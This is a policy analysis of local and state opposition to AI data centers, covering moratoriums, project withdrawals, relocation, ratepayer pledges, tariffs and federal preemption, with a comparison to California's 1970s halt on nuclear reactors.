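Large developers often hold land in several places so they can switch if one site fails. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, many now withdraw before a vote, because opponents in other counties could cite a formal rejection. They then look for a friendlier government, change the design or choose land that needs fewer approvals. Developers withdrew from 20 of the 46 projects in Gutierrez's study.

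Local rules can give developers a reason to withdraw a proposal before a vote. In September 2025 Google withdrew a proposal in Franklin Township, Indianapolis, minutes before the council's deciding vote. Google would have had to wait a year to reapply if the council had rejected the proposal, but only three months after withdrawing it. In Pittsylvania County, Virginia, supervisors voted 5–2 in April 2025 not to let the developer Balico withdraw a proposal for a data center and gas plant, then voted 6–1 to reject it.

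The trackers do not follow every canceled project to see whether its developer built elsewhere, so nobody knows how much of the canceled capacity was moved rather than lost. Most AI computing can happen far from its users, but each move takes time, and the new site needs its own power supply and permits.

Moving projects may also become harder as opposition spreads. In June 2026, Knuhtsen and colleagues argued that moratoriums had mostly affected places where companies planned to build little. Maine had less than 5 megawatts planned, and four Indiana counties with moratoriums had no data centers. But in August, Texas, one of the main destinations for projects leaving other states, stopped approving grid connections. If the pause lasts long, developers will have fewer good alternatives.

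### Moving abroad

Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, and companies kept building in nearby countries. Two of the large sites that Epoch AI tracks are close to Singapore. One is in Nusajaya, across a narrow strait in the Malaysian state of Johor. It grew from the equivalent of 34,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 280,000 in January 2026. The other, on the Indonesian island of Batam, had reached the equivalent of 84,000 H100s by April 2026.

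Singapore's pause may have helped to establish the region's data center industry, but it does not fully explain either site. Both grew mainly after the pause ended, and cheaper land and power could also have attracted companies. Singapore is a small city with neighbors close enough to serve its users, so its pause was in some ways more like a county's refusal than a nationwide U.S. halt, which would require companies to replace many gigawatts at once.

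The Gulf states are trying to attract projects on that scale. Epoch AI expects a Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates to have the capacity of 2 million H100 chips by January 2028, more than half of what Meta plans for its Hyperion site in Louisiana. But the Emirati project was under way by mid-2025, before most of the American cancellations, so local opposition in the United States probably did not prompt it.

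Developers also face opposition abroad. The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm STL Partners that public opposition has disrupted $42 billion of data center investment in Europe, compared with $77 billion in the United States. Another tracker counted more than 70 European projects that opponents blocked or curtailed between January and April 2026. Some countries will still welcome data centers, but a company leaving Virginia cannot assume that Ireland or the Netherlands will be easier to build in.

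Companies have another reason to stay in the United States, because delay is expensive. Cheap electricity abroad does not make up for a year's wait, so a foreign site is attractive mainly if it can open sooner. Companies would also need permission to export advanced chips to some countries.

### Growth at existing sites

Companies can still expand approved sites when communities refuse new data centers. Amazon's New Carlisle campus more than doubled its computing capacity between June 2025 and March 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to more than double again by March 2028. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, doubled in the first five months of 2026. Opponents can still challenge later phases, but a site with land, zoning and a grid connection has already passed most of the points where residents could stop it.

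Companies can also rent computing capacity from each other. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which xAI built for its own models. A developer that loses a planned site may therefore be able to keep training by renting capacity from a competitor.

A site that cannot get more power can still add computing capacity by replacing its chips with more efficient ones. At the largest sites, capacity has doubled every seven months and power every ten, so computing capacity per watt has doubled about every 23 months. If operators replaced all their chips at that pace without using more power, their capacity would grow by about 40 percent a year. Replacing chips that often would be very expensive, and the growth would still be far below the recent trend at the largest sites, where capacity has more than tripled each year.

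## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Opponents of data centers have won many votes and some court rulings, but of the large projects named in the table, they have ended only the Digital Gateway. Of these cases, only the federal moratorium bill makes rules on AI models a condition.

| Case | Main complaint | Who decided | Tool | Result | Did building continue? | Rules on AI models? |
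|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Gateway, Virginia | Land | Courts and a new county board | Lawsuit over public notice | Developers withdrew | No, and no replacement site is known | No |
| Project Blue, Arizona | Water | Tucson City Council | Refusal to annex the site | Developer switched to air cooling | Yes, on the same site | No |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Subsidy | Voters | Referendum | Large future subsidies need a vote | Yes, on the same site | No |
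| Virginia's tax exemption | Subsidy | Legislature | State budget | Exemption stayed, with a new electricity tax | Yes | No |
| Georgia, New Jersey and Virginia elections | Electricity bills | Voters | Elections | Critics of high bills won | Yes | No |
| Memphis and Southaven | Air pollution | Regulators and a federal court | Permit appeals and a lawsuit | The lawsuit continues | Yes, with turbines across the state line | No |
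| Saline Township, Michigan | Farmland | Township board | Refusal to rezone | Developer sued and the township settled | Yes, on the same site | No |
| Maine's moratorium | Bills, grid and environment | Governor | State bill | Governor vetoed it | Yes | No |
| New York's moratorium | Bills, grid and environment | Governor | Executive order | State permits on hold since July 2026 | Only projects outside the order | No |
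| 41 local ballot measures | Mostly local costs | Voters | Bans, zoning and referendums | Opponents won 40 | Unknown for most | No |
| Federal moratorium bill | AI risks, jobs and local costs | Congress | National halt | Congress has not passed it | Yes | Yes |

### Patterns and exceptions

Most of the governments that have stopped data centers have no power over AI models. New York's state government is the exception, but it has kept its data center pause separate from the RAISE Act. Congress could act on both data centers and models but has so far acted on neither.

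Local refusals lasted only when no other authority could get around them, which is why Tucson and Saline Township failed and Prince William County's new board succeeded.

Opponents also tended to win too late. Port Washington's voters restricted subsidies after the city had granted the large one, and Georgia's new commissioners took office just after the old commission had approved a huge expansion of the power supply. Some governments now act before a developer applies. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists several, including Harpersville, Alabama, which adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighboring towns. Independence County, Arkansas, also had no proposal when it adopted a moratorium lasting through 2031. Acting early avoids lawsuits over existing approvals, but a developer that has not yet bought land loses little by going elsewhere.

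Voters have been more hostile to data centers than officials have, except in the Harwood and Clarksville votes. The town of Jay, Maine, also wanted its project. The table covers prominent disputes, so it probably overstates how often a proposal causes a serious fight.

### Promises to pay for power

Companies have responded mainly to the complaint about electricity bills. On January 13, 2026, Microsoft announced its Community-First AI Infrastructure plan. The company promised to pay electricity rates that cover the full cost of the infrastructure it needs, turn down local tax breaks and replenish more water than its data centers consume, according to tED magazine's *Microsoft Launches “Community First” AI Infrastructure Plan*. Microsoft's *California*, a page about its Santa Clara County campus, also lists promises of local jobs and investment in AI training and nonprofits. These are company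 policies, so a town could enforce them only by putting them into a contract or permit.

On March 4, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Trump (2026), in *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation*, sets out what they agreed to do:

- build, bring or buy enough new power generation to meet their data centers' needs
- pay for all the grid upgrades that serve those data centers
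- "voluntarily negotiate" separate electricity rates, and pay them whether or not they use the power
- invest in local communities and help grid operators keep the supply reliable

The proclamation sets no deadline or penalty and names no agency to check whether the companies comply. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*, describes the approach as self-commitment by the industry rather than new legal mandates. Utilities including American Electric Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority signed the pledge later, according to the White House's *President Trump Unites Industry and State Leaders to Protect American Ratepayers* (2026). *Trump speaks about Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (Rowe, 2026) reported that Trump was expected to announce in July that 23 governors had signed too.

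A company can support the pledge and still dispute what it owes. Utility Dive reported that Microsoft told federal regulators it was "fully committed" to paying for the infrastructure its data centers need, while contesting a minimum charge proposed by the transmission company ATC. Microsoft argued that large customers could pay twice, that the fee for leaving early was too high and that the plan failed to protect households. Those objections may be fair, but the pledge has no method for settling them.

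Paying in full may also not be enough to protect other customers. In the earlier example of a capacity market, the need for one extra power plant raised the price for every plant from $30 to $270. If a data center pays $270 for the extra plant, it pays the market price for what it uses, but everyone else's cost still rises from $3,000 to $27,000. The data center could prevent this only by bringing a new plant that could sell at the old price. The companies promised new generation, but new gas plants in PJM have typically waited years for a grid connection.

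### Large-load tariffs

A large-load tariff sets special electricity terms meant to make very large customers pay the costs they cause. It typically requires a long contract, a minimum monthly payment and a fee for leaving early, much like DTE's contract for The Barn. Unlike the White House pledge, a tariff is binding, because a regulator approves and can enforce it.

State regulators set most of these terms, but federal regulators have begun to add their own. On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six regional grid operators, including PJM, to justify or change their rules for customers of 50 megawatts or more. According to *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, by the law firm White & Case, the main changes would require a large customer to guarantee a minimum contribution to the cost of the transmission system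 and back the guarantee with credit. If the data center never opened, its developer would still owe that amount, so other customers would be less likely to pay for unused power lines.

FERC also wants to limit a practice called netting. Under netting, a 300-megawatt data center with a 250-megawatt gas plant on its site could pay transmission charges on only the remaining 50 megawatts, even though it would need the grid for all 300 if the plant broke down. FERC's preliminary view is that this is unfair to other customers.

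The orders mostly concern transmission, so they would not by themselves stop data centers from raising capacity prices. They also leave retail rates to the states. A bill in the House would require state regulators to consider making large customers pay the full cost of new generation and transmission, but the regulators could reject the idea, according to E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*. Google and Microsoft support the bill. Brookings argues that protections for ratepayers must go beyond voluntary commitments.

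Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* points out that rules like these could make computing more expensive. The effect on frontier AI would probably be small, because even doubling a data center's electricity price for five years would cost only about 6 percent as much as building and equipping it.

### On-site power and payments to communities

A data center that generates all its own power doesn't have to raise anyone's electricity bill. But these data centers usually burn gas, so opponents may object to air pollution instead, as they did in Memphis and at Project Jupiter.

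The Stratos project in Box Elder County, Utah, shows how little such an offer can achieve. Its developer plans to generate all its power on site and says the project will use less water than the farming it replaces. The Washington Examiner's *We've seen the data center hysterics before* (2026), an opinion article by former Trump aide Alex Pfeiffer, cites both points as reasons to support the project. Yet more than 3,700 people filed protests with the state's water rights agency, and after the county approved the project, opponents began a referendum campaign.

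Payments to communities have had mixed results. In Osage County, Oklahoma, a volunteer fire department turned down $250,000 from Google because accepting it might reduce public support for the department (Thompson and Richesin, *New data center legislation roundup, April 2026*, 2026). In nearby Tulsa, the developer Host Digital won a unanimous exemption from the city's moratorium. Its chief executive, Harmol Samra, said in Heatmap News's *The Developer that Builds Local Support with ‘Right-sized’ Data Centers* (2026) that the company asks for no tax breaks and usually sets up a community benefits program. But Host Digital was also converting an existing bitcoin mine, which added little new demand for power, and it builds data centers of 20 to 100 megawatts, far smaller than the largest AI campuses.

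Some Republicans in Congress want to make community benefits binding. Representative Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania proposed a bill that would deny federal tax incentives to developers without an enforceable community benefit agreement, according to Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* (2026). It would also make it harder for companies to sue a town that rejects a data center, which might have helped Saline Township.

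### Have the offers reduced opposition?

A good test would compare similar towns that did and did not receive a binding offer. National figures are much cruder, and they are mixed. Data Center Watch counted fewer blocked or delayed projects in the quarter after the companies signed the White House pledge. But half of the cancellations Heatmap counted through September, by cost, came in the following quarter.

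Public opinion moved against the industry over the same period. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) notes that a year earlier most people had no interest in data centers, and those with a view were evenly split. By September, large majorities opposed having one nearby, and more people would have preferred to live near a steel mill than near a data center. The November ballot measures followed. The companies' promises did not stop opposition from growing, although it might have grown faster without them. The figures cannot show how residents would respond to an offer they could enforce.

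### The industry's campaigns

Supporters of data centers are also spending to change public opinion. Build American AI, an advocacy group tied to the pro-AI political committee Leading the Future, had about $50 million in August 2026. *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (Curi, 2026) reports that the group planned to start with advertising and grassroots work in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) traces the group to the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The industry's largest trade association has also set up local groups in eight states, with names such as Virginia Connects. Their ads in five of those states have had nearly 54 million views on YouTube.

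Build American AI accepts some state regulation of the industry. It praised Governor Greg Abbott of Texas for making companies pay for the infrastructure they use, even though he had just paused approvals for new grid connections. The group expects voters to support data centers that cover their own costs, bring in tax revenue and give communities a choice.

Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on ads about data centers during the 2026 general election, and nearly all of the ads were negative (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026, *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war*). Democrats paid for $140 million of this and Republicans for $28 million. The firm that tracked the ads found none that made an openly positive case for data centers.

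Voters in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin decided 25 of November's 41 local measures, and data center opponents won all 25. That is a poor result for Build American AI, but its campaign had begun only two months earlier, and the group said it was focusing on the issue rather than particular races. It plans to expand as state legislatures write bills for 2027.

### Attempts to override local refusals

The federal government could try to take the decision away from states and towns. Reason considers this more likely than states overriding their own towns, because governors have turned against data centers too. Congress has already limited local control over cell towers through the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which bars towns from refusing a tower because of radio emissions that meet federal standards. The law firm Bracewell (2026) cites gas pipelines and long-distance power lines as further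 precedents, and the firm's Scott Segal said that data centers were "too important" not to build.

So far, the White House has mostly left siting to the states. In December 2025, Trump ordered his advisers to draft a law overriding state AI rules. His order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says the draft must not override lawful state rules on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", with an exception for generally applicable permitting reforms. Government Technology reported that the framework the White House released in March 2026 would also let states decide where data centers can go but bar them from regulating AI development.

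The exception in the December order applies only to the proposed law. The order also directs the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it does not expressly protect data center moratoriums from such challenges. Trump has objected to at least one moratorium. He demanded that New York reverse its pause the day after it began, and Governor Hochul refused within hours, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump calls New York’s data centre pause a ‘terrible decision’*. Overcash (2026), in *How Trump can fight data center bans*, argued in November that the president already had the legal tools to override state moratoriums and should use them quickly.

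Republicans in Congress are divided over data centers. In March, the House Judiciary Committee postponed work on a bill to limit federal lawsuits against data center permits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers* (2026). In August, Barrett, a Republican, proposed the *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* (2026), which would prevent federal law from displacing state or local authority over data centers on non-federal land. The AI Now Institute has little else in common with Barrett, but it wants the same protection in any federal moratorium.

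If Congress adopted the White House framework, states could still regulate data center buildings but would lose much of their power to regulate AI models. A state that wanted to influence frontier AI might then have to use its rules on land, water and electricity.

### Can a complaint about money support demands about AI?

The difficulty is that companies can afford to settle most material grievances. By the PJM market monitor's figures, data centers added an average of about $7.3 billion a year to the cost of the last four capacity auctions, which is less than 1 percent of what Moody's expected six large companies to spend in 2026. One percent of The Barn's cost would come to about $190,000 for each resident of Saline Township. A company facing a year's delay might well pay that much, and would probably prefer that to letting a government decide which models it can release.

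Companies have not made offers on that scale, partly because few towns have been able to demand them. Each company also has reason to let the others pay to protect ratepayers, because if one paid for enough new power plants to lower prices across PJM, its competitors would benefit without contributing. This is a reason for binding rules on every large customer, which some of the companies already support.

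Residents who refuse any payment are harder to satisfy, but they are not necessarily allies of AI safety advocates. The fire department in Oklahoma, for example, was worried about its standing with its neighbors. Someone who wants to keep farmland as it is has no reason to let a company build on it in return for a safety test.

A material grievance could still support demands about AI indirectly. It can win enough votes for a halt to construction and give a government a legal reason to impose one. The government could then make rules on AI a condition for ending the halt, as the federal moratorium bill would. California did something close to this with nuclear power in the 1970s.

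### How California halted new reactors

A 1976 California law halted approval of new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a permanent way to dispose of their most radioactive waste. A state commission had to confirm that the disposal technology existed, and the legislature could reject its finding. The law grew out of Proposition 15, a ballot initiative that voters defeated and that was more clearly about safety than the law was.

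Two utilities, Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison, sued in 1978. They argued that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the federal government sole control of nuclear safety and so overrode California's law. The trial court agreed, but the appeals court did not. In 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the halt in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Commission* (FindLaw).

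Under Justice Byron White's opinion, the federal government regulates radiation hazards and the construction and operation of nuclear reactors. States decide whether they need more electricity, which kinds of power plant to allow, how land can be used and what customers pay. A state therefore could not ban new reactors on safety grounds, so California needed another reason to ban them.

The state argued that the lack of a disposal site was an economic problem. Used fuel was accumulating in storage pools at the reactors, and a plant that ran out of space might have to shut down, which could leave customers paying for a reactor that produced no electricity. The court accepted this explanation and declined to investigate whether legislators were actually motivated by safety, partly because a legislature's motives are hard to establish. It concluded that states could slow or stop nuclear development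 "for economic reasons", and that Congress could change the law if it objected.

Justices Harry Blackmun and John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but thought a state could ban new reactors even for safety reasons. The legal scholar Tarlock (1983) also approved of the result but criticized the court for giving little guidance on when federal law overrides state law. The same waste is a safety problem because it might leak and an economic problem because it fills up storage pools, so a legislature could choose the reason that would survive in court.

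The halt may also have influenced federal policy. In December 1982, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed a law to finance and build permanent disposal sites. Justice White wrote that one of its purposes seemed to be persuading states to allow reactors again. The Senate had voted to declare that the new law satisfied conditions like California's, but the House removed that language to avoid overriding the states. This is a rare example of a state blocking construction and Congress then acting on the related safety problem. Decades later, however, the country still had no permanent disposal site for fuel from commercial reactors.

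### What else stopped nuclear construction

The Supreme Court's decision came too late to cause the national slowdown. By Pfeiffer's figures, American utilities ordered more than 40 reactors in 1974 and placed their last order for decades in 1978, a year before the accident at Three Mile Island made the public much more afraid of nuclear power. *States in Energy Regulation* (1983) cites a New York Times headline from the week of the decision, "Little Effect Seen From Reactor Ban".

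Economic conditions explain much of the decline. Demand for electricity grew by about 7 percent a year until the 1973 oil crisis and far more slowly afterward, leaving utilities with plans for plants they no longer needed. Interest rates rose above 10 percent by the end of the decade. Reactors also cost much more and took much longer to build than utilities had expected, partly because safety requirements kept changing.

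Opposition worsened these problems by adding delay. A utility that borrowed $1 billion at 12 percent would owe $1.76 billion after five years without revenue. In California, the trial court found that the two utilities would revive their nuclear plans if the state's restrictions were struck down. The utilities later told the Supreme Court that they would not build unless most of the state's other approval rules for power plants were also removed, so the waste law was only part of the obstacle.

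Local governments had the most power when a federal rule depended on their cooperation. After Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant needed an evacuation plan before it could operate. Suffolk County, New York, concluded in 1983 that it could not evacuate the area around the Shoreham plant and refused to take part in planning. With the state's support, the county kept the finished plant, which cost roughly $6 billion, from ever operating commercially.

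The same tactic only delayed the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. Massachusetts refused to help plan an evacuation, but in 1988 President Reagan ordered federal officials to step in when local governments would not cooperate, and Seabrook opened in 1990. It now supplies nearly 8 percent of New England's electricity.

Opposition therefore helped end nuclear construction, but at a time when demand was weak and costs were rising. Pfeiffer gives opposition most of the blame and warns that a temporary halt can become permanent once suppliers and skilled workers leave the industry. That is a serious risk with any long halt. His article also claims that half of the data centers planned for 2026 had been delayed or canceled, but Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis have convincingly disputed this.

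### How data centers differ from reactors

Utilities in the 1970s often had good financial reasons to cancel a reactor that opponents had delayed. An AI company whose data center is delayed by opponents usually still wants the computing capacity and can afford to look for another site.

Data centers are also faster to build than nuclear reactors and less tied to a location. Planning and building a reactor took 12 to 14 years, while a data center can take little more than four years from land purchase to opening. A utility needed its reactor close enough to supply its own customers, but a data center can serve users on another continent. California's law made it difficult to build nuclear plants to supply Californians, whereas a similar law on data centers would not prevent a company from training models in Texas and selling them to Californians.

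The location of the danger matters even more for efforts to win rules on AI. People living near a reactor feared an accident at that reactor, so local opponents and national safety campaigners wanted many of the same protections. People living near a data center bear its noise and higher bills, but they have no more reason than anyone else to fear a dangerous AI model, because it could harm people far from the data center.

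This would also make California's legal argument harder to copy. Nuclear waste was both a safety problem and a cost to electricity customers, so a single condition addressed both. With AI, the costs come mainly from the building and its power supply, while the safety problem comes from the model. A state could try to connect them by arguing that customers would be left paying for unused power plants if a later federal safety rule forced an AI company to stop using its data centers. The state could then refuse new sites until the federal government had settled its safety rules. This argument is more speculative than California's, because an operator could use the same computers for other work.

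For now, states do not need to rely on electricity costs to justify regulating AI, since no law gives the federal government sole control over AI safety the way the Atomic Energy Act does for reactor safety. New York can regulate frontier developers openly through the RAISE Act. If Congress did bar states from regulating AI development, halting data center construction because of electricity costs might be one of the few tools they had left. A halt would be most likely to survive in court if the state could show that the costs were real.
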